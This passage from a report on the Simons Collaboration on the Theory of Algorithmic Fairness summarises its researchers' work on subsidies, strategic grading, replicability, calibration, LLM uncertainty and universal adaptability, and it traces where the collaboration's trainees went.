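- Between 0.40 and about 0.85, it persuades only people whose private hint favors ambition. Their choices carry information again, and the community can learn its way out.
- Above about 0.85, everyone takes the money. Later people attribute those choices to the subsidy and return to the modest option when it ends.

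Blum and colleagues extend this to several communities with different best options. A government that doesn't know which option suits which community can choose the subsidy at random, because a subsidy of the wrong size leaves a community where it was. They acknowledge that their model omits the risk and upfront investment that make ambitious choices hard for poor people, so it is useful for showing the danger of oversized subsidies but not for setting a particular amount.

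### Schools that grade strategically

Katrina Ligett of the Hebrew University studies how institutions describe the people they represent. *Access to Population-Level Signaling as a Source of Inequality* (Immorlica, Ligett and Ziani, 2018) compares a school that reports its grades honestly with one that chooses its recommendations to get as many students as possible into a university. The university knows each school's policy and admits any student who is at least as likely to be strong as weak.

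In a simple example, two schools each have 1,000 students, 300 of them strong. Each school judges a student correctly 80 percent of the time, so 380 students at each get high grades, including 240 of the strong ones. The honest school gets those 380 admitted. The strategic school also recommends 124 students with low grades, chosen at random. Exactly half of its 504 recommended students are then strong, so the university still accepts them all.

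If the university also uses a standardized test that is right 75 percent of the time, students at the honest school need both a high grade and a pass to get in. A student with a high grade who fails the test is more likely to be weak than strong, and a pass does not make up for a low grade, so only 215 get in. The strategic school responds by giving everyone the same recommendation. The university must then rely on the test alone, and it admits all 400 students who pass, of whom 225 are strong.

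| School | Admitted without the test | Admitted with the test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 380 | 215 |
| Strategic | 504 | 400 |
| Gap | 124 | 185 |

The test helps the university, which admits a higher proportion of strong students from both schools. But it widens the gap between the schools, because the honest school's students have to pass two noisy assessments and the strategic school's students only one. The effect depends on the amount of noise, so the result is a reason for caution about adding a test, not a general argument against testing.

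Ligett has also shown that a bank may benefit from making some loans that look risky, since it never learns whether the people it turns away would have repaid. Another project, on data cooperatives, combines legal and technical remedies for harms that privacy protection alone cannot prevent.

### Incomplete and corrupted data

Constantinos Daskalakis of MIT works on learning from data with systematic gaps. Data are truncated when a segment is missing, for example every salary above a threshold. The average of the remaining salaries is too low, and collecting more data in the same way does not correct it. A statistician has to assume something about the shape of the full distribution to infer the missing part from the visible part. Self-selection is a related problem in which people's own preferences determine who appears in the data. Manolis Zampetakis, a former student of Daskalakis, surveyed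 their joint methods for both problems at the 2023 meeting.

Daskalakis has since turned to diffusion models, which generate images and other data by learning to remove noise. They normally need many clean examples, which can be hard to get. A high-quality MRI scan, for example, keeps a patient in the machine for longer. According to the Simons Foundation, Daskalakis and colleagues developed ways to train these models on corrupted examples, alone or mixed with clean ones. Diffusion models can also memorize their training data and reveal it, so someone might corrupt the examples on purpose to protect sensitive information.

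Jamie Morgenstern of the University of Washington studies a different problem, which is how to learn from several data sources that do not match. Hospitals serve different populations and record different attributes, and even the relationship between symptoms and disease may vary between them. Pooling their records can produce a model that works for the largest hospital but fails at others. According to the Simons Foundation, Morgenstern, Christopher Jung and Pranjal Awasthi formalized how to combine such sources and for which new populations the resulting model has a guarantee.

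### Replicable algorithms

Toniann Pitassi, who according to Columbia University has moved there from Toronto, helped start the theory of replicable algorithms. Let S and S′ be two independent samples from the same distribution, and let r be the algorithm's random choices, which are the same in both runs. Algorithm A is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution,

Pr[A(S; r) = A(S′; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

The outputs must be identical, not just close. Suppose two laboratories estimate the same rate and get 0.496 and 0.506. Rounding to the nearest tenth turns both into 0.5. But if the true rate were near 0.55, one laboratory might round down and the other up, however much data they collected. Any fixed rule has points like this, because its answer has to change somewhere as the true rate moves from 0 to 1.

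The laboratories can solve the problem by shifting the whole rounding grid by a random amount. A boundary then falls between two estimates 0.01 apart only about 10 percent of the time. They have to use the same shift, because two different grids would usually give different answers. Halving the failure rate requires estimates twice as close together, which takes about four times as much data.

At the 2024 meeting, Pitassi presented replicable algorithms for standard statistical tasks and for any problem that a differentially private algorithm can learn. The Simons Foundation gives the replication crisis in science as the motivation, so the link to fairness is indirect. A bank could use such an algorithm to ensure that a loan decision doesn't depend on which sample it drew, but a replicable algorithm can also discriminate consistently. In 2026 Blum presented a version for decisions made one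 at a time against an adversary. The best achievable performance in that setting is still unknown.

### Cryptography and its bearing on fairness

Huijia (Rachel) Lin of the University of Washington works on program obfuscation, which makes code unintelligible without changing what it does. Formally, if two programs of the same size compute the same function, no efficient test should be able to tell their obfuscated versions apart. With Aayush Jain and Amit Sahai, Lin constructed such a scheme from three well-studied conjectures that certain problems are hard to compute. Cryptographers value this kind of obfuscation because they can build many other tools from it.

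The Simons Foundation's *2027 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* lists Shafi Goldwasser under Berkeley and MIT. She works on deniable encryption, which lets the sender of an encrypted message later claim convincingly to have sent a different one. *The Multiple Faces of Deniability* (Ostrovsky, 2025) traces the idea to a 1996 paper by Canetti, Dwork, Naor and Ostrovsky. Deniable encryption could discourage vote buying, because a buyer could not verify how a voter had voted. With Agrawal and Mossel, Goldwasser built a version that also allows officials to add up encrypted votes without decrypting them. Its encrypted messages stay short, but encryption takes longer when the chance of detection must be smaller. Her later scheme with Coladangelo and Vazirani removes this limitation but needs a quantum computer for encryption.

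Rothblum's work on verifiable data science has a clearer use in fairness. In an interactive proof, a powerful party answers questions from a much weaker one to convince it that a calculation is correct. Rothblum adapts these proofs to data analysis, where the checker must also establish that the data were correct and representative. The checker needs far less data and computing time than the original analysis, and producing the proof takes little more work than running the analysis. A regulator could, in principle, use such a system to check a company's claim about its error rates without repeating the whole study.

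Obfuscation could help that regulator by letting auditors run a company's scoring program without seeing its trade secrets. It could also defeat an auditor who needs to read the code, which is the highest level of access in Dwork's work on outcome indistinguishability. Goldwasser's most direct contribution to fairness uses multicalibration rather than cryptography. With Kim, Reingold, Christoph Kern and Frauke Kreuter, Goldwasser used it to make estimates from one population that remain valid for others, even if nobody knows in advance which ones.

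The collaboration's case for including cryptographers is mainly about method. Reingold told the Simons Foundation that fairness resembled cryptography in the 1980s, when many basic definitions were still missing, and compared the many definitions of fairness to cryptography's many notions of secrecy. In Communications of the ACM, he described the aim as "a rigorous language that could translate to actual algorithms." The Simons Foundation's founding list of problems also included adversarial parties, which cryptographers routinely plan for. The argument from method is persuasive for definitions such as outcome indistinguishability, but it is a much weaker reason to count obfuscation or deniable encryption as fairness research.

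### Generative AI

At the 2024 meeting, Ashia Wilson of MIT gave a talk on generative AI in which she asked where researchers should direct their efforts and how such systems could reflect values like equity and transparency. Most definitions of fairness compare a score or a decision with an outcome, but a chatbot's reply is open-ended text, and there may be no single correct answer to compare it with.

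The 2025 meeting took up this problem of measurement. Hoda Heidari of Carnegie Mellon examined how measures of bias developed for prediction carry over to general-purpose systems. Adam Tauman Kalai of OpenAI proposed studying "first-person fairness", or fairness toward the person using the chatbot. A résumé screener is used to judge someone else, but a chatbot may give its own user worse help based on clues about who that user is. Kalai and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning after the initial training significantly reduced harmful biases in ChatGPT. OpenAI was assessing its own product, but the researchers designed the evaluation method so that others could apply it to future chatbots.

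Other speakers connected generative AI to the collaboration's earlier concerns. Raghavan, Kleinberg's co-author on monoculture, considered what happens when many people produce content with the same AI. Kate Donahue of MIT described a hiring model in which a more accurate AI tool can lead to worse social outcomes if the firm also knows, for instance, whether candidates already have jobs. The philosopher Annette Zimmermann argued that easy access to AI tools does not give the public control over how companies develop and release them.

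## Postdocs and students, and where they went

The Simons Foundation counts postdocs and students among the collaboration's members, but its web page for the grant names only Reingold. The other names have to come from acknowledgments in papers, reports on the annual meetings and people's own web pages. Recruitment had begun by December 2020, before the grant started, when PennNETS (2020), a University of Pennsylvania account, shared a tweet in which Roth invited theorists to apply for postdocs on fairness in the new collaboration.

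Acknowledgments are the best of this evidence because they usually list each author's funders separately. They can also show that someone has moved. Han Shao credited the collaboration in February 2024, but nine months later *Probably Approximately Precision and Recall Learning* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) listed Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) as the source of Shao's support. A talk at an annual meeting is weaker evidence, since the foundation invites outsiders and pays speakers' travel costs, and a joint paper with a PI is not evidence of funding.

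Acknowledgments or foundation reports show that six people received support from the collaboration or were members of it. The last column gives each person's latest recorded post, which may be out of date.

| Name | PI or host | Role | Evidence of support | Latest post on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gal Yona | Rothblum | PhD student, Weizmann Institute | Acknowledgments of *Outcome Indistinguishability* | Research scientist, Google Research (2025) |
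| Lee Cohen | Reingold | Postdoc, Stanford | Acknowledgments, February and November 2024 | Postdoc, Stanford (2026) |
| Han Shao | unconfirmed; has written with Blum | unconfirmed | Acknowledgments, February 2024 | Harvard CMSA (November 2024) |
| Jessica Sorrell | unconfirmed; has written with Pitassi | Postdoc, University of Pennsylvania | Simons Foundation, 2024 meeting report | University of Pennsylvania (February 2024) |
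| Lunjia Hu | unconfirmed | unconfirmed | Paper acknowledgments | unconfirmed |
| Sílvia Casacuberta | unconfirmed; has written with Reingold | Researcher, Stanford | Acknowledgments, October and November 2026 | Stanford (November 2026) |

### Gal Yona and decisions from imperfect scores

Gal Yona did a PhD under Rothblum and worked on both outcome indistinguishability and the Clalit risk scores. The collaboration and Google both funded Yona, but it is unclear how they split the funding. On a web page from that time, Yona mentions a Google PhD fellowship and internships with Dwork at Microsoft in 2019 and at Google in 2021, but not the collaboration.

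Calibration tells a doctor how to use a risk score, but real scores are never perfectly calibrated. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, ask how the doctor should allow for the error. Suppose that treating a patient who would otherwise fall ill brings 19 units of benefit, and treating one who would not does 1 unit of harm. A patient whose true risk is r then gains, on average,

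19r − (1 − r) = 20r − 1.

Treatment is worthwhile if r is above 0.05. With perfect calibration, the doctor can simply treat everyone who scores above 0.05.

Now suppose the scores may be wrong by up to 0.08, and a patient scores 0.04. The true risk could be anything from 0 to 0.12. If the doctor treats and the risk is 0, the loss is 1 unit. If the doctor does nothing and the risk is 0.12, the patient misses a gain of 1.4 units. A doctor who wants to minimize the worst possible regret should therefore treat, even though the score is below the usual threshold. The two regrets are equal at a score of 0.02, which becomes the new threshold.

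The general rule depends on the usual threshold t and the largest expected error α:

- If t is below α/2, treat everyone.
- If t is between α/2 and α, use the threshold 2t − α.
- If t is between α and 1 − α, keep t.

Near 1, the rule reverses, and the doctor should treat fewer people. The adjustment matters only near the ends of the scale because a risk must be between 0 and 1. A score of 0.04 can understate the risk by the full 0.08 but overstate it by only 0.04. In the middle of the scale, the two errors balance.

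Rothblum and Yona tried this on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, 23 percent of whom died within six months. Planning for the largest error at any score often made decisions worse, because high scores were rare and had large errors. A version of the rule that uses the average error worked better. It helped when the model had learned from few patients, but it made decisions considerably worse when there was plenty of data and α was set too high.

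Their most relevant test for fairness used patients who had been deprived of oxygen. The model did not have this information, and its scores were much less well calibrated for them. At some thresholds, using the model was worse for these patients than treating everyone or treating no one. The cautious threshold with α at 0.2 effectively removed the harm. Multicalibration is meant to prevent the same failure by correcting the scores, whereas Rothblum and Yona keep the scores and change the decision. However, someone has to choose α before seeing the new patients.

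### From risk scores to language models

According to a Google Research staff page, Gal Yona now works on factuality in large language models, with an emphasis on robustness and uncertainty. A chatbot's user, like the doctor, has to decide how much to rely on a prediction, but the chatbot usually states its confidence in words.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, turn the problem into a comparison of two numbers. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give a claim, judging only by its wording. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. For an answer that makes several claims, the score is

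faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a model states without hedging that Barack Obama was born in 1961, but 8 of its 20 further answers give another year. Its confidence is 0.6 and its decisiveness is 1, so the answer scores 0.6. The answer would score 1 if the model had added a hedge that readers take to mean "60 percent likely."

The researchers tested five models from OpenAI and Google on two sets of factual questions, giving each level of confidence equal weight. A model that never hedges scores about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, none of the models hedged, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When told to hedge if unsure, Gemini Ultra scored highest, reaching 0.70 on one set of questions, but adding worked examples to the prompt lowered its score to 0.53. The hedges had little relation to the models' confidence. The models date from early 2024, so these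 results are a poor guide to current ones.

A model can be faithful without being accurate. If it gives the same wrong year 21 times, it scores 1 for stating that year without hedging. *MetaFaith* (2025), another of Yona's papers, found that techniques for matching a model's stated confidence to its accuracy can make it less faithful to its own uncertainty. The paper instead proposed a set of prompts modeled on how people reflect on their own thinking, which improved faithfulness by up to 61 percent.

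Google Research lists two more papers that apply related ideas. One lets a model that is unsure of an exact date give only the year, which raised accuracy by nearly 20 points on average. Like the cautious threshold, this gives up something to avoid a worse error. The other takes several answers to a question and weights each by the model's confidence before choosing one. This method needed over 40 percent fewer answers than a simple majority vote, but the best-calibrated measure of confidence was the least useful for it. Calibration describes averages over many questions, so it need not help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

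### Other supported trainees

Lee Cohen and Han Shao work on strategic classification, in which people can change their features to get a better result. For example, a university might want students whose ability merits a test score of at least 70, when a preparation course adds 5 points without making anyone a better student. If everyone who needs the course takes it, a cutoff of 75 admits exactly the qualified students. If some cannot afford it, the same cutoff rejects a qualified student who scores 72 without it. The university also has to learn from scores that applicants have already inflated, and each new cutoff changes who takes the course.

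Cohen and colleagues proved that essentially any family of decision rules that can be learned from honest data can also be learned when people manipulate their features. The learner needs more data when each person has more ways to manipulate, but the amount grows only logarithmically with the number of ways. The theorem shows that accurate decisions are possible in principle, but not that they are fair to people who find manipulation harder.

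Cohen did a PhD at Tel Aviv University under Yishay Mansour, then was a research assistant professor at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, where Blum works, before becoming a postdoc with Reingold. It is unusual to move from a fixed-term faculty title to a postdoc. On the same home page, Cohen lists a NeurIPS 2026 paper with Kleinberg and Reingold, "Monoculture Robust Learning", an example of a trainee connecting two of the collaboration's sites.

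Jessica Sorrell, whom the Simons Foundation calls "a collaboration postdoctoral fellow", studies replicability in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Replicability is harder here than in estimating a rate from a sample, because a small chance difference can change all the data that follow. For example, a robot that happens to turn left early on will see different surroundings from one that turns right. With Eric Eaton, Marcel Hussing and Michael Kearns, Sorrell developed algorithms that very probably settle on the same policy in two separate runs, even when the program must explore an environment that behaves randomly. The foundation describes this work, which appeared in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2023), as the first formal replicability result for control problems. A sequel, *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*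 (2025), also credits the collaboration and covers environments with too many possible situations for a program to learn about each one separately.

Lunjia Hu helped explain why ordinary training can produce multicalibrated scores without any correction. Hu, Parikshit Gopalan and three co-authors considered the neural network with the lowest squared error at each size. If a small network could detect a pattern of errors larger than α in the best large one, attaching the small network to the large one would correct the pattern and reduce the squared error by about α². As with the corrections in the multicalibration algorithm, this can happen only about 1/α² times as the networks grow, or about 100 times when α is 0.1. At every other size, the best network is already multicalibrated for any group that the small network can detect. Training does not always find the best network, so the theorem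 makes multicalibration plausible in large models but does not guarantee it in a particular one.

### Michael P. Kim and universal adaptability

Michael P. Kim helped introduce multicalibration at Stanford and finished a PhD there in 2020, before the grant began. Kim then went to the Miller Institute for Basic Research in Science at Berkeley. *Universal Adaptability*, the slides Kim and Kern (2022) prepared for a talk in Maryland, lists that affiliation. *Outcome Indistinguishability* has five authors, and Kim is the only one who did not credit the collaboration. The bibliographic listing *Michael P. Kim* includes papers up to January 2025 but gives no post after Berkeley, so a later move to Cornell is unconfirmed.

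Kim's main work with the PIs in this period applied multicalibration to problems outside fairness. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022), written with Goldwasser, Reingold and Frauke Kreuter, is about how to use data from one population to estimate an average in another. Suppose 80 percent of the patients in a hospital's records are under 65. Ten percent of the younger patients and 40 percent of the older ones develop some illness, or 16 percent overall. If age is all that matters, the rate should be 25 percent in a nearby town where half the people are over 65.

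The standard method is propensity score reweighting. An analyst mixes equal numbers of records from the hospital and the town and estimates e(x), the probability that a record with features x came from the hospital. Each hospital outcome then gets the weight

w(x) = (1 − e(x)) / e(x).

In the example, younger patients get a weight of 0.625 and older patients 2.5, and the weighted average is 25 percent. The analyst has to repeat the estimation for every new town.

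Kim and colleagues instead train one predictor on the hospital's data. It gives younger people a score of 0.1 and older people 0.4. Averaging the scores of the town's residents gives an estimate of 25 percent. In another town, where 80 percent of residents are older, the same predictor gives 34 percent with no further training. A predictor that gave everyone 0.16 would also be calibrated at the hospital, but it would estimate 16 percent in both towns.

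The reason this works is short enough to give in full. Weighting the hospital's outcomes by w(x) yields the town's true average, and weighting the hospital's scores p(x) in the same way yields the average score in the town. With y for the outcome, the error of the estimate is therefore

|average over the hospital's patients of w(x)(y − p(x))|.

The paper uses a weak form of multicalibration, equivalent to multiaccuracy, that keeps this quantity below α for every function w in a chosen collection. If the collection includes the right weights for a town, the estimate for that town is correct to within α, even though nobody knew about the town during training. If it includes only approximate weights, the error grows by at most the average gap between them and the true weights. A predictor is universally adaptable if, for every target population, its error is at most slightly larger than that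 of propensity scoring.

Both methods assume that people with the same recorded features have the same chance of illness everywhere. If older people in the town breathe dirtier air and the records omit air quality, both estimates will be too low. Groups that are rare in the source can also make the estimates unreliable. If older people were 1 percent of the hospital's patients and half the town, each would get a weight of 50, and with 1,000 records the estimate would depend heavily on ten people.

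Kim and colleagues report that their method is also competitive with propensity scoring in experiments on data. One of the paper's two reviewers was Pitassi, another of the collaboration's PIs. This connection matters little for the proof, which any reader can check, but somewhat more for the choice of experiments. The method's clearest practical advantage is that a hospital could publish its predictor, and a town that can't afford its own study could use it without collecting anything beyond its residents' features.

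The idea quickly reached survey researchers. Kern (2022), in *Universal Adaptability*, presented it at a conference on public opinion research as a way to draw conclusions from non-random samples. Kim's bibliography also includes an R software package and a 2024 extension from averages to treatment effects.

### Students and co-authors without confirmed support

Six people, including Kim, have studied with PIs, written with them, or spoken at the annual meetings, but there is no clear evidence that the collaboration paid them.

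| Name | Connection | Evidence of support | Latest post on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael P. Kim | Co-author of Reingold, Rothblum, Dwork and Goldwasser | none | Miller Institute, Berkeley (2022) |
| Emily Diana | PhD student of Roth and Michael Kearns | a joint paper credits the collaboration | Carnegie Mellon, due to start September 2024 |
| Charlotte Peale | Speaker at the 2026 meeting | none | Stanford (February 2026) |
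| Natalie Collina | Co-author of Roth; speaker at the 2026 meeting | none | University of Pennsylvania (February 2026) |
| Christopher Jung | Co-author of Roth and Morgenstern | none | unconfirmed |
| Manolis Zampetakis | Former student of Daskalakis; speaker at the 2023 meeting | none | unconfirmed |

Diana has the best-documented career of the six. According to a profile at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC), Diana finished a PhD in statistics at Pennsylvania in 2023, became a research assistant professor at TTIC and was due to join Carnegie Mellon's business school as an assistant professor. Diana also co-wrote the paper on pessimism traps, whose acknowledgments include the collaboration.

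Peale works on a limitation of calibration that also bears on Yona's research. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance that a reader will find a comment offensive. Readers may be evenly split, or the model may not have understood the comment. A calibrated score looks the same in both cases, though more training data could help only in the second. Peale and colleagues define higher-order calibration, which separates the two kinds of uncertainty with formal guarantees. According to the abstract of Peale's 2026 talk, published by the Simons Foundation, its practical use is to decide whether a small model, a larger one or a human expert should handle a question.

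Collina studies what happens when a doctor consults an AI system. If they share the goal of an accurate diagnosis but know different things, repeated exchanges can produce better predictions than either could make alone. Collina and colleagues then drop the assumption of a shared goal. For example, two drug companies might each supply a model. Both value the patient's health, but each also wants to sell its own drug at the other's expense. Averaging their goals cancels the sales motives and leaves only the patient's health. The researchers prove that in equilibrium, when no supplier can gain by changing its behavior alone, competition can serve the doctor as well as a perfectly aligned supplier would, provided some weighted average of the suppliers' goals matches the doctor's. This condition fails if all the suppliers are biased in the same direction, for instance toward prescribing more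 drugs of every kind.

### Destinations

| Latest known position | Supported trainees | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0 | 1 |
| Industry | 1 | 0 |
| Further postdoc | 1 | 1 |
| Still at Stanford or Pennsylvania | 2 | 2 |
| Unconfirmed | 2 | 2 |

The faculty member is Diana, whose appointment had not yet started when TTIC published the profile. Shao counts as another postdoc because of the Harvard funding, although the acknowledgment does not give a job title. Sorrell's next post is unconfirmed because the latest record is of the postdoc.

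The list of supported trainees is probably less than half complete. It has six names, but would have at least 13 if each of the 13 founding PIs had hired just one person. None of the six is known to have been a student or postdoc of Goldwasser, Lin, Pitassi, Ligett, Daskalakis or Morgenstern, though Sorrell has written with Pitassi. These PIs presumably also used their shares of the grant to hire people. Pranay Tankala of Harvard is missing because Tankala's acknowledgment gives a Simons grant number but no program name. No supported trainee appears in the faculty row, but this is weak evidence about their careers, because the latest records for Shao and Sorrell are from 2024 and either could have taken a faculty job since.
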